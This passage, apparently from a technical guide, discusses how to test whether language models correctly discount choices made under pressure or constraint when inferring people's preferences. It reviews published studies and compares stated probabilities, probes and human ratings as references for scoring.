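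The last column of the table also shows that the index exaggerates the difference. The index falls by four fifths from the top row to the bottom, but the discount fraction falls only from 0.95 to 0.65. A reasoner who allows for other causes learns little from the effect and so has little to discount.

The students' answer format may also have lowered their index. They moved a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. The students' average answers spanned 66 points across the problems, and those of the four models in the first paper spanned at least 78. If the slider pulled every answer towards 50 by the same proportion, it would have lowered the index but left the discount fraction unchanged, because the fraction's numerator and denominator would have shrunk by the same proportion.

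One part of the test doesn't depend on base rates. The problems present the two causes as independent, so learning that one is present should not change the probability of the other while the effect is still unknown. Most models' answers fit this rule, and the students' answers did not. A discounting test can include the same check. If Maya's manager recommends the lentil to everyone, the recommendation alone is no evidence of what Maya likes. If a system lowers its estimate that she likes lentil before she has chosen anything, it is doing something other than discounting.

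In the 2026 paper, Dettki and colleagues also added irrelevant text to the prompts, such as a sentence about interest rates in a problem about something else. Many models then explained away less, and more of them treated the independent causes as related. Written reasoning largely restored the original pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed across eight versions of the prompts, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a lot unless it reasoned first. The cluttered problems weren't given to people, so there is no human drop to compare with. Because irrelevant text can change a model's answers, the constrained version of a test item should be no longer or more cluttered than the free version. Otherwise, some of the measured discount may come from the clutter.

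### Letting the model supply the parts

In the restaurant study by Gelpí and colleagues, GPT-4o misread a walk to a closed restaurant when asked directly but did much better when a program applied Bayes' rule to its estimates of each action. A second experiment shows where the direct method fails. It used ten walks, seven models from 2024 or earlier, and an ideal observer. This observer assumed that the walker expected any unseen restaurant to be open with probability 0.95 and that the walker moved at random one time in a hundred.

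| Method | Models whose answers correlated significantly with the ideal observer's |
|---|---|
| Asked directly for the posterior, with or without reasoning | 0 of 6 |
| Model works through all the steps in one answer | 2 of 6 |
| Model estimates each action's probability, then calculates the posterior itself | 3 of 7 |
| Model estimates each action's probability, and a program calculates the posterior | 7 of 7 |

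When the program did the arithmetic, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, and GPT-4o had the highest. Even the small models could therefore usefully predict what a person with given tastes would do, but most of them couldn't use those predictions to infer a person's tastes.

The paper's last example is the closest to Maya's lunch. Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, among other things, but on three of the occasions illness, location or a lack of options decides the meal. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a probability of 62 percent to three hypotheses on which Alice likes plain or comfort food. It gave less than 5 percent in total to the two true hypotheses, which named Thai and Indian food. An even split over all 20 hypotheses would have given those two 10 percent. GPT-4o had treated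 the constrained meals as free choices. When the program applied Bayes' rule, the two true hypotheses got 37 percent.

The example is only a demonstration, since it covers four meals eaten by one simulated person. Gelpí and colleagues did not calculate an ideal answer for this case, so 37 percent may still be too low or too high. GPT-4o is also several generations behind the models of late 2026. Still, the example shows what a complete failure to discount looks like, and that a model can make this error even when it has the information needed to avoid it.

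### Consistency with a model's own predictions

The same two-step method can test a model without an outside reference. The tester asks the model how likely people with each preference are to make the choice, applies Bayes' rule to the answers, and compares the result with the model's answer when asked directly about the preference. A gap means that the model's judgments contradict one another.

Suppose a system estimates that 98 percent of people who prefer lentil and 42 percent of people who prefer chicken would take the lentil on the manager's recommendation, and that Maya is equally likely beforehand to prefer either dish. These estimates imply a 0.70 probability that she prefers lentil, given that she took it. If the system answers 0.85 when asked directly, the inconsistency is 0.15. An answer of 0.85 would be consistent only if about 17 percent of people who prefer chicken took the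 lentil on the recommendation.

If the true rate is 42 percent, comparing the two answers shows where a fault lies.

| Stated share of chicken-lovers who comply | Direct answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.70 | No fault found |
| 0.42 | 0.85 | Judges the pressure correctly but doesn't use it |
| 0.17 | 0.85 | Consistent, but underestimates the pressure |
| 0.17 | 0.70 | Two errors that cancel out |

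The system in the third row would pass a pure consistency test, so the tester still needs a measured or stated compliance rate. The system in the fourth row would pass an ordinary test of the direct answer, but probably only by luck. The tester should put the questions in separate conversations, because a model that has just given the compliance rates may infer what they are for.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In November 2024, they ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and read its judgments from its next-word probabilities. In their story, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers tested every combination. In some prompts they asked which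 container Jason would open, and in others they told the model which one he had opened and asked what he believed or liked.

They then told a second story with the same structure. The character is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is a romance, an action film or both. Waiting replaces the walking in the first story. If GPT-4o applied one general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, its answers to one story should have predicted its answers to the other.

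| GPT-4o's judgment | Correlation between the stories | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes and likes, together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

Inferences about what the character liked hardly transferred. If discounting transfers as badly, a score from thirty canteen scenarios would be little evidence of how the system judges job offers or holiday bookings.

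The materials may explain some of the weakness. An 85-minute wait could reasonably put someone off more than a walk across a room, so graded answers need not match exactly. A bigger problem is that the researchers included every combination of belief and action. On their account of rational choice, Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes. In 45 of the 162 questions about his tastes, he crosses it even though his beliefs give him no reason to, whichever fruits he likes. No inference about his tastes is clearly right in those cases, so a tester should leave them out. But they make up only a little more than a quarter of the questions, so they can't easily account for a correlation as low as 0.18.

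Muchovej and colleagues then checked GPT-4o's consistency within each story in two ways. The strict test compared its inferences with the results of applying Bayes' rule to its own predictions. The looser test checked only whether GPT-4o, when given the beliefs and desires it had inferred, would predict the action the character had taken. They expected near-perfect results from any system with a single causal model, but GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both stories.

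The looser test is unsuitable for measuring discounting because a system can pass it without discounting at all. Suppose Maya takes lentil soup, the only soup left, and the system concludes that she certainly prefers lentil. Feeding that preference back in gives the right prediction, because someone who prefers lentil would take it. The system has made the mistake of using the likelihood alone. Only the strict comparison detects this, because it also includes what Maya would have done if she preferred chicken.

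### Recommendations, probabilities and beliefs

In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 9B with the ideal assistant at three stages of the same judgment: the flight each copy recommended, the probability it gave to each of the three flights, and its beliefs about what the user valued. They measured the beliefs with *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity.

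Both copies gave their top-ranked flight a higher probability than the ideal assistant did. A tester who used next-word probabilities directly would therefore have judged the copies overconfident, even when they recommended the right flight. For their main comparison, the researchers sharpened the ideal assistant's probabilities to match those of the copies. This is reasonable for studying how the copies work, but in a test of discounting it would remove the error the tester is looking for.

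The probabilities also showed how bad the mistakes were, which a count of correct recommendations does not measure. When the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations chose the wrong flight, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the assistant's second choice and 17 percent to the last. The copy trained on users' true choices gave them 48 and 26 percent.

Next, the researchers had a program calculate the recommendation from the beliefs they had decoded from each copy. Agreement with the ideal assistant rose only from 84 to 86 percent for the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations, but from 69 to 78 percent for the copy trained on true choices, so the latter had inferred some things about the user that it did not use in its answers. The small models in the restaurant study improved in a similar way when a program did the last step.

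A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity to insert a different belief and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should have. The copy trained on the assistant's recommendations scored 0.77 on a measure where chance is about 0.5, and the other copy scored 0.52.

The study doesn't measure discounting directly, because every flight in the task was available and no user was misinformed. One of its variations could easily be adapted to do so. The researchers replaced either one or three of a user's choices with random ones, and agreement with the ideal assistant fell significantly only with three. If the prompt also said which choices were random, the model should discount them completely, and the tester could check whether they left its beliefs unchanged.

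### The same verdict with different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) shows that agreement on one question can hide disagreement on another. Wu and Dreher gave a story to five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b). In the story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and he either stays silent or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. For each ending, the models answered as 200 simulated survey respondents, rating Bauer's character and motives on scales from 1 to 6 and giving all the ratings in one reply.

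For the version that 125 people also read, the models' average character ratings for the four endings correlated with the people's ratings at 0.90 to 0.95. The next table shows how each rating changes when he reports the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
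| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm others | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Every model thought that reporting the fraud showed a greater wish to help, but people did not. People also suspected more hostility in someone who reported a colleague, while the models showed little or no such suspicion. Motives are much closer to preferences than character ratings are, so a tester who measured discounting through moral verdicts could miss a model's large error about what the person wanted.

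The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 percent of replies gave the maximum rating on all three questions about duty, so the scale could not register anything stronger.

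In a follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) put the motive questions to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on 20 and 21 October 2026, one question per request. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated him as more eager to help than people did (by 0.59 to 1.59 points), less self-interested (by 0.10 to 1.46) and less hostile (by 0.08 to 1.71). Models released more than two years after GPT-4o therefore still judge his motives more charitably than people do.

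This is evidence about the models' baseline ratings of people more than about discounting, because nobody in the story limits Dr Bauer's options or pressures him. The baseline still affects a discounting test. A system that rates most people as generous by default will give a high rating to a museum visitor who donates in front of a stern attendant, even if it discounts the donation completely. The tester needs to know the system's baseline to tell whether a high rating comes from that default or from a failure to discount. Three of the Claude models answered without reasoning, and Opus 5.5 reasoned at a low setting. The result may not hold for the same models at full effort, because reasoning greatly changed GPT-4o's candy rankings.

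To test whether a model's ratings reflect its internal state, Wu and Shi used Gemma 4 12B, whose internals can be inspected. They calculated its rating from the probabilities it gave the digits 1 to 6, so an even split between 4 and 5 would count as 4.5. At the same point in the prompt, they applied a probe for each motive. They had trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that state different reasons for the same act. They put both the rating and the probe reading on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

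| Motive, when he tells the hospital | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Wish to help others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm others | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and harm, Gemma's ratings and the internal reading were both low, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. For duty and helpfulness, its ratings were well above the internal reading. Correcting the answers afterwards might therefore fix the inflated ratings for duty and helpfulness, but it could not add suspicions of self-interest or harm that the model never formed. The mechanism is known only for Gemma. A probe also detects only what lies along the direction it was trained on, so a low reading doesn't prove that the model has no other representation of the motive.

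### Answers in words

Some tests ask for verbal ratings instead of numbers. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to rate people's responsibility or blame for a bad outcome as no, low, medium or high. The scenarios vary whether a person acted freely and whether they could foresee the harm, which are closely related to pressure and ignorance. In one, a general who doesn't know that workers are inside a building lets a platoon leader choose the target. The platoon leader knows about the workers and orders the strike anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries it out.

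The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same level as two psychology experts 58 percent of the time. Its rankings of who was more responsible or blameworthy within a scenario had an average rank correlation of 0.627 with theirs. Most models matched the experts' exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked people better on blame. Which task or system scores higher can therefore depend on whether the measure is exact agreement or rank correlation.

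Four levels are too few to measure graded discounting. If "high" covers everything from 0.75 to 1, a system can lower its judgment from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing its answer. Yu and colleagues also kept only the questions on which both experts agreed, which probably removed many of the partly constrained cases that matter most for testing discounting.

Replacing the levels with words like "unlikely" and "probable" also makes it harder to compare a model's answers with a person's. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that 19 models and human respondents attach to such words, and found that the models' numbers were higher on the whole, especially for negative words such as "improbable". If a model and a person both call it unlikely that Maya prefers lentil, they may therefore mean different things, and a tester who converts both answers with the same table would miss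 any difference.

Free-text answers show what a model mentions without being asked about it. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete a sentence about why an insurance employee had reported his colleagues or kept quiet. At most 1 percent of its completions mentioned a wish to harm them, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised the model's figure to between 55 and 93 percent, while a control sentence about moving an armchair left it between 0 and 7 percent. The model could evidently attribute malice but needed a reason in the story to do so. Similarly, a model might discount pressure correctly when a question mentions it but never consider it otherwise. Asking "Why did Maya take the lentil?" before any question about the manager would show whether the model considers the pressure without being asked about it.

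### Choosing a method

Each method loses or distorts something that a discounting test needs.

| Method | What it provides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | The order of the cases | Hides how large the discounts are |
| Stated probability | A judgment on the posterior's scale | Changes with reasoning, clutter and unstated assumptions |
| Repeated yes-or-no answers | The share of each answer | Can be all or nothing when the belief is in between |
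| Next-word probabilities | A graded judgment from a single run | Can be more decisive than the evidence allows |
| Predictions combined by Bayes' rule | The judgment the model's expectations imply | Gives the model credit for the program's arithmetic |
| Internal probe | An estimate of what the model represents | May find information that the model never uses |

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting the yes answers may not show how likely it considers yes to be. A model that assigns a 70 percent probability to Maya preferring lentil, and always gives the likelier answer, will say yes every time. Liu and colleagues found this kind of repetition when they tested models on a random sample of 1,000 gambles. Models that reasoned in writing gave the same answer every time, even at a setting meant to produce variety. With Maya, the share of yes answers would then be 100 percent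 both after the free choice and under the manager's pressure, so the measured discount would be zero.

For most purposes a stated probability should be the main measure, because users would see it and it needs no special access. The tester should allow the system as much reasoning as it has in normal use, and separately report results without reasoning. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that asking for several estimates at once does not reliably correct a biased answer. The study compares each stated probability with the exact posterior and also checks how steeply the answers rise with the base rate. In log odds, the slope should be 1. A tester can measure this slope by varying the stated popularity of lentil soup while keeping the manager's influence fixed, which shows whether a wrong posterior comes from neglecting the base rate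 or from misjudging that influence.

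## When the computed answer and the human answer disagree

When the normative and human references differ, a system cannot match both. A tester needs to find out why they differ before treating either as correct, because published disagreements have had quite different causes.

### Three disagreements

The model and the students disagreed slightly in the candy experiment by Jern and colleagues. The model tied the five single-bag choices in last place with the eight in which every bag contained X. If the students had also tied all 13, each would have had a rank of 7, counting up from last place. Instead, they gave the single-bag choices average ranks from 4.2 to 6.3 and the other eight average ranks from 10.3 to 12.3.

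The disagreement was larger with electric shocks. In one case, someone accepted shocks X, A, B and C to avoid the single shock D. Hardly anyone would do that unless all four shocks were mild, so ranking the choices by the mean utility of X makes this one the strongest evidence of tolerance for X in the set. But the choice doesn't show whether X is milder than A, B or C, so ranking by the probability that X is the most tolerable shock puts it only 19th from the bottom. The students gave it an average rank of 28.5, which matches neither calculation. They also disagreed with one another more about this choice than about any other, with a standard deviation of 14.4 places.

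The third disagreement concerns goals. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 adults in Japan an agent collecting coloured parts on a grid to build a product. There were several copies of each part, so the agent could take many routes to any product. The participants saw the start of its path and rated how likely each of four products was to be its goal. Full inverse planning compares all the routes to each product, so a path counts against a product that the agent could have built by a much shorter route. Its answers correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings. A second model, which favours plans that are easy to predict from the agent's path so far, reached 0.92. Full inverse planning fitted the ratings less well the more types of part the agent still had to collect, while the second model's fit showed no such trend.

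Five questions help sort out disagreements like these. They are best asked in order, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

### Is the gap larger than rater noise?

Suppose an instructor tells students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. Half the students support higher fees and half oppose them, and 98 percent of supporters and 50 percent of opponents comply. By the same calculation as in the pressure model, the probability that a student who wrote the essay supports higher fees is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50) = 0.66. Raters estimate this probability at 0.75 on average.

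With only 16 raters and a standard deviation of 0.20 in their ratings, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average rating runs from about 0.64 to 0.86. That interval includes 0.66, so the tester has not yet found a disagreement. With 100 raters, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.79, which excludes 0.66, so the gap needs an explanation.

In a test with 50 cases, two or three normative answers would fall outside these intervals by chance even if people and the model agreed perfectly. The largest gaps also tend to be partly due to chance, so the tester should collect new ratings for those cases before trying to explain them.

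Noise can't explain the candy or shock results. For candy, the average ranks of the 13 uninformative choices have standard errors of about one place or less, and the two groups are about six places apart. For shocks, the noise ceiling is about 0.99, which is too high for noise to be the explanation.

### Did the raters and the model answer the same question?

The likely explanation for the shocks is that "tolerance for X" has two meanings and different groups of students used different ones. This explanation needs a new test, because Jern and colleagues found the pattern only after seeing the data and chose the cut-off for grouping students that gave the most informative groups.

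A tester could ask half of a new sample "How well can this person bear shock X?" and the other half "Is X the shock this person minds least?" If the explanation is right, the first group should rank the person who accepted four shocks near the top, and the second group should rank that person below the middle. Each wording would then have its own normative answer and human reference, and much of the disagreement should disappear.

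The wording may also explain the single-bag result. Someone could reasonably rank "she made no choice" below "her choice had nothing to do with X" while believing that neither is evidence. Asking the students for a probability before and after each choice would show whether their beliefs about X differed between the two kinds of case. If neither kind of choice changed their answers, they would agree with the model after all.

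### Did they share the same assumptions?

Suppose the gap between 0.66 and 0.75 remains after both checks. The tester asks the raters what share of opponents would write the essay if told to, and they guess a third. With 98 percent compliance among supporters, this guess implies a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.33) = 0.75, which is the answer they gave. The raters reasoned correctly from a wrong belief about how often opponents comply. Teaching them Bayes' rule would not change their answer, but telling them the true compliance rate should lower it to 0.66.

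The tester also needs to ask about the baseline. Raters who know that half of opponents comply, but think that 60 percent of students support higher fees, should also answer 0.75:

(0.60 × 0.98) / (0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.75.

The calculation should use each rater's own figures rather than the averages. Suppose half the raters guess that no opponents would comply and the other half guess that two thirds would. The average guess is a third, which implies an answer of 0.75. But the individual guesses imply answers of 1.00 and 0.60, which average 0.80.

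When raters' answers don't fit their beliefs, the tester can divide the gap between their answers and the normative answer into two parts. Suppose raters who guess one third give an answer of 0.80, which is 0.14 above the normative answer of 0.66. The answer that fits their belief is 0.75, so their mistaken belief accounts for 0.09 of the gap (0.75 − 0.66) and their reasoning accounts for the other 0.05 (0.80 − 0.75).

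Michael Morris and Richard Larrick collected probabilities of this kind in 1995. According to Walker and colleagues, they repeated the Castro experiment and also asked readers, for example, how likely an opponent of Castro was to write in his favour if instructed to. Readers' judgments of the writer's attitude were consistent with their own beliefs about how strongly the instruction compelled people.

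On average, these readers assumed that 85 percent of people would comply, more than the 67 percent Sherman counted in his essay study. If both figures describe opponents, and 98 percent of supporters comply, the probability that a writer who complied is a supporter is 0.54 using the readers' figure and 0.59 using Sherman's. Readers who believed the higher compliance figure would therefore discount slightly too much, the opposite of the mistake in the tuition example. But Sherman's students wrote about a different subject under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that the Castro readers were wrong about compliance.

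Forsyth made a similar check for individual students. He asked 221 of them how common each attitude to seatbelts was, and how likely people with each attitude were to write the essay they had read. He then combined each student's figures by Bayes' rule. The results correlated at 0.58 with the students' ratings of the writer's attitude, so their stated beliefs explain only part of their judgments. The students also rated the writer before estimating how likely people were to write the essay, and some may have chosen estimates that fitted their ratings. Asking for the estimates first would remind them of the pressure before they rated the writer. A tester can ask each question of a separate sample, but can then check consistency only for the group.

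Walker and colleagues acknowledge that two errors together could also produce the classic results. Readers might wrongly believe that the instruction compels everyone, and then fail to discount fully. Walker and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that readers estimate the pressure reasonably and reason correctly from that estimate. The readers' own estimates can help decide between the two explanations, because someone who says that every opponent would comply and still gives a probability of 0.75 has made a reasoning error.

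Raters may also miss or reject a fact that the case states. Jennings told 246 people that the writer of an essay on the death penalty had been randomly assigned a side, but some still thought the writer had some control over it. On a scale from −4 to 4, these raters inferred an average attitude of 1.21 in the direction of the essay, compared with 0.73 for those who understood the assignment. A tester should therefore ask raters about the stated facts afterwards and separately analyse those who misunderstood them.

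The disagreement over the single-bag candy choices can't be explained by the students assuming that the chooser could refuse every bag, which the model doesn't allow. An option to refuse would make accepting a single bag stronger evidence of preference. If each candy is worth 1 or 2 and refusing is worth 0, the mean utility of X is 1.45 after someone accepts a single bag of X, and 1.41 after someone takes X with A when the other bag contains X with B. The students ranked the two kinds of choice in the opposite order.

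People can also share a model's assumptions but be unable to carry out the calculation. Nakahashi and Yamada think this happened with the products, because observers can't evaluate every possible route. Listing the length of each route beside the grid could test this. If the ratings then moved towards full inverse planning, the participants had probably accepted its assumptions but could not apply them unaided. Some participants' ratings fitted full inverse planning better than the second model even without this help.

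### Does anyone know the true preference?

The raters in the tuition example reasoned consistently from their beliefs and were still wrong. Jennings distinguishes whether a judgment fits the judge's other beliefs (*internal consistency*, or coherence) from whether it fits the facts (*external validity*, or accuracy). Morris and Larrick's results concern coherence, so they don't show whether readers judge writers accurately.

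Testing whether people judge a writer's attitude accurately requires knowing that attitude. In a 1989 study that Jennings summarizes, Glenn Reeder and two colleagues had participants judge the attitudes of other participants who had written essays under constraint, then compared these judgments with the attitudes the writers reported. The judgments were closer to the positions in the essays than to the writers' own attitudes. Jennings concludes that people's judgments in such experiments are probably inaccurate, even if they are coherent.

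This evidence is a more serious problem for the human reference than a gap between people and a model, because it doesn't depend on the model's assumptions. It doesn't show that any particular normative answer is right, though, and that answer needs the same test. A tester could ask students privately about tuition fees, have an instructor request the essay some weeks later, and count the supporters among those who write it. The normative answer is accurate if 66 percent are supporters, but if 75 percent are, the raters were right and one of the model's inputs was wrong. The tester would need about 200 essays for an 80 percent chance of telling the two apart.

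The tester should ask for the students' views before they write, because arguing for a position can change what people think of it.

When this evidence exists, the tester should use it to decide which reference to trust for those cases. It always exists for simulated choosers, but for most everyday cases nobody has measured the true preferences, so the tester has to choose a reference on other grounds.

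### What is the score for?

One argument for the normative reference is that a system should not copy human mistakes. Suppose a canteen plans its menus from what staff eat when their managers are present. If its software discounts those choices too little, the canteen will order more of what managers recommend and less of what the staff like, even if most people would have made the same inference. Gilbert and Malone also use the word "error" for any departure from a rational baseline, whatever its causes or consequences. They note that critics have questioned this practice, because such departures need not cause harm and experiments don't always give people a fair chance to avoid them.

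A more basic objection is that the baseline may be wrong. Under the older norm of complete discounting, a system that gave the correct answer of 0.66 in the tuition example would have lost marks, because the expected answer was 0.50.

Human reference judgements can protect against such errors, since people may rightly consider something the model omits. Walker and colleagues discuss a 1976 experiment in which observers judged a woman's behaviour, some believing she was talking about sex and others politics. An embarrassing topic should have explained some of her apparent anxiety, yet observers who thought the topic was sex judged her to be a *more* anxious person. The psychologist Yaacov Trope later argued that people also use the situation to interpret what they see. Fidgeting may look like anxiety when the topic is sex and like boredom when it is politics. A model that starts from "she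 behaved anxiously" omits this step and would count a reasonable inference as a failure to discount.

This defence could excuse any judgment, because people might always know something that the model leaves out. Anyone who relies on it should identify the missing factor, add it to the model, and check whether this closes the gap between the model's answers and people's answers on new cases. The results of Reeder and his colleagues are also a reason not to trust people's judgments by default.

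The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West examined a way to choose between a norm and people's first answers. If a norm is sound, people who understand it better should be more willing to accept it. In work published in 1999, they tested whether more reflective and more able people gave the normative answer more often, and whether people moved towards that answer after reading arguments for and against it. The results supported the norm on some problems but not on others.

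In the tuition example, the tester could show raters the calculation that gives 0.66 and the best argument against it, then ask them again. If most accepted 0.66, that would support the norm. If they understood the calculation and still preferred 0.75, the tester should ask what they think the calculation leaves out.

However, raters' acceptance of an argument does not prove it right, because they may give in when it sounds expert. A confident case for complete discounting might once have persuaded many of them to answer 0.50. People may also agree with the discounting principle in the abstract and then abandon it in practice, as Gilbert and Malone observe. The tester should therefore check whether raters apply the norm to new cases without a reminder.

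Liu and colleagues question whether AI systems should have a single target, because people expect others to choose more rationally than they do, and a system can't match both human expectations and behaviour. They propose training a separate model for each. A model of human behaviour could stand in for participants in a study, while a model aligned with expectations would not imitate habits such as sacrificing quality to save effort. They also suggest, without testing it, that training on text written by people may bring a model closer to human behaviour, and training on people's ratings of its answers may bring it closer to human expectations.

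Separate targets make sense for simulations, but a single system that infers preferences may need data on both how people behave and how its users expect them to behave. To judge the essay writer correctly, the system needs the actual share of opponents who comply. If it instead uses its users' expectation that only a third do, it will misjudge the writer as they do. It may still need that expectation to explain why its answer differs from theirs.

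Separate training may not always be necessary either, because a model may already be able to predict less rational choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

If a system acts on what people want, the normative reference is the better standard, provided its inputs come from measured behaviour. Human ratings that disagree with it are still useful, because the calculation may have left something out. If a system predicts how observers will judge someone, such as how a jury will view a confession made under pressure, human ratings are the right standard even when the observers are mistaken.

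### Reporting three distances

The report should give the distance from the system to the norm, from the system to people, and from people to the norm, whichever reference the tester prefers. The next table gives an example with four versions of the tuition essay, in which the instructor applies different kinds of pressure. In every version, half the students are supporters and 98 percent of supporters comply. The human answers follow from the raters' guesses about compliance, and the three systems are invented.

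| Opponents who comply | Raters' guess | Normative answer | Human answer | System D | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The average distance between people and the norm is 0.13. System D is 0.01 from the norm and 0.12 from people, and System E is the reverse. System F is 0.10 from the norm and 0.14 from people, so it matches neither closely.

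A system's average distance from people and its average distance from the norm can differ by at most the average distance between people and the norm. If people and the norm were only 0.02 apart, a system close to one would also be close to the other, and the tester could not tell which it followed.

Scoring systems against an average of the two references hides the difference that matters most. Systems D and E would both be 0.05 from the average, although they give opposite answers about whether people's mistakes should count. In the second version of the essay, the highest-scoring answer would be about 0.70, which is neither what the evidence supports nor what people believe.

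Comparing all three rankings also helps show whether a system resembles people only because both resemble the calculation. For electric shocks, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's ranking and at 0.74 with the calculated one, while people's ranking correlated at 0.93 with the calculated one. If GPT-4o resembled people only because both resembled the calculation, its correlation with people should have been about 0.74 × 0.93 = 0.69. The actual correlation was much higher, so GPT-4o differed from the calculated ranking in some of the same ways people did. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may use some of the same rules of thumb as people.

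### Choosing cases that separate the references

A test can show whether a system follows people or the computed answer only in cases where the two differ. Nakahashi and Yamada designed their nine tasks so that full inverse planning and their own model favoured different products. This makes the comparison sensitive, but it also means the correlation of 0.77 probably understates how well full inverse planning fits people in ordinary cases. A tester should therefore report results for cases chosen to produce disagreement separately from results for a representative sample.

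The chosen cases should include some in which people discount too little and some in which they discount too much. Otherwise a constant error can look like agreement with people. System F's answers, for example, are always 0.10 above the norm. In the first two versions of the essay, people's answers are also above the norm, and System F is only 0.04 from them. In the last two versions, people's answers are below the norm, so System F is farther from people than from the norm.

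A simple index can summarize the pattern:

pull towards people = sum of (system − norm) × (people − norm) / sum of (people − norm)².

The index is 0 for a system that always gives the normative answer and 1 for a system that always gives the human answer. Cases where people and the norm agree add nothing to either sum. The index is 0.10 for System D and 0.90 for System E. For System F, it is 0.70 in the first two versions but 0 across all four, because people's departures from the norm in the two directions cancel out. A value of 0 doesn't mean a system is accurate, so the tester should always report the index with the three distances.

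The tester can also find out why a system gives the human answer by presenting each case with and without the true compliance rate. If System E switches to the normative answers when given the rates, its earlier answers probably relied on the same mistaken assumptions about compliance that people make. If its answers don't change, it isn't using the rates correctly, and better information about human behaviour won't be enough to fix it.
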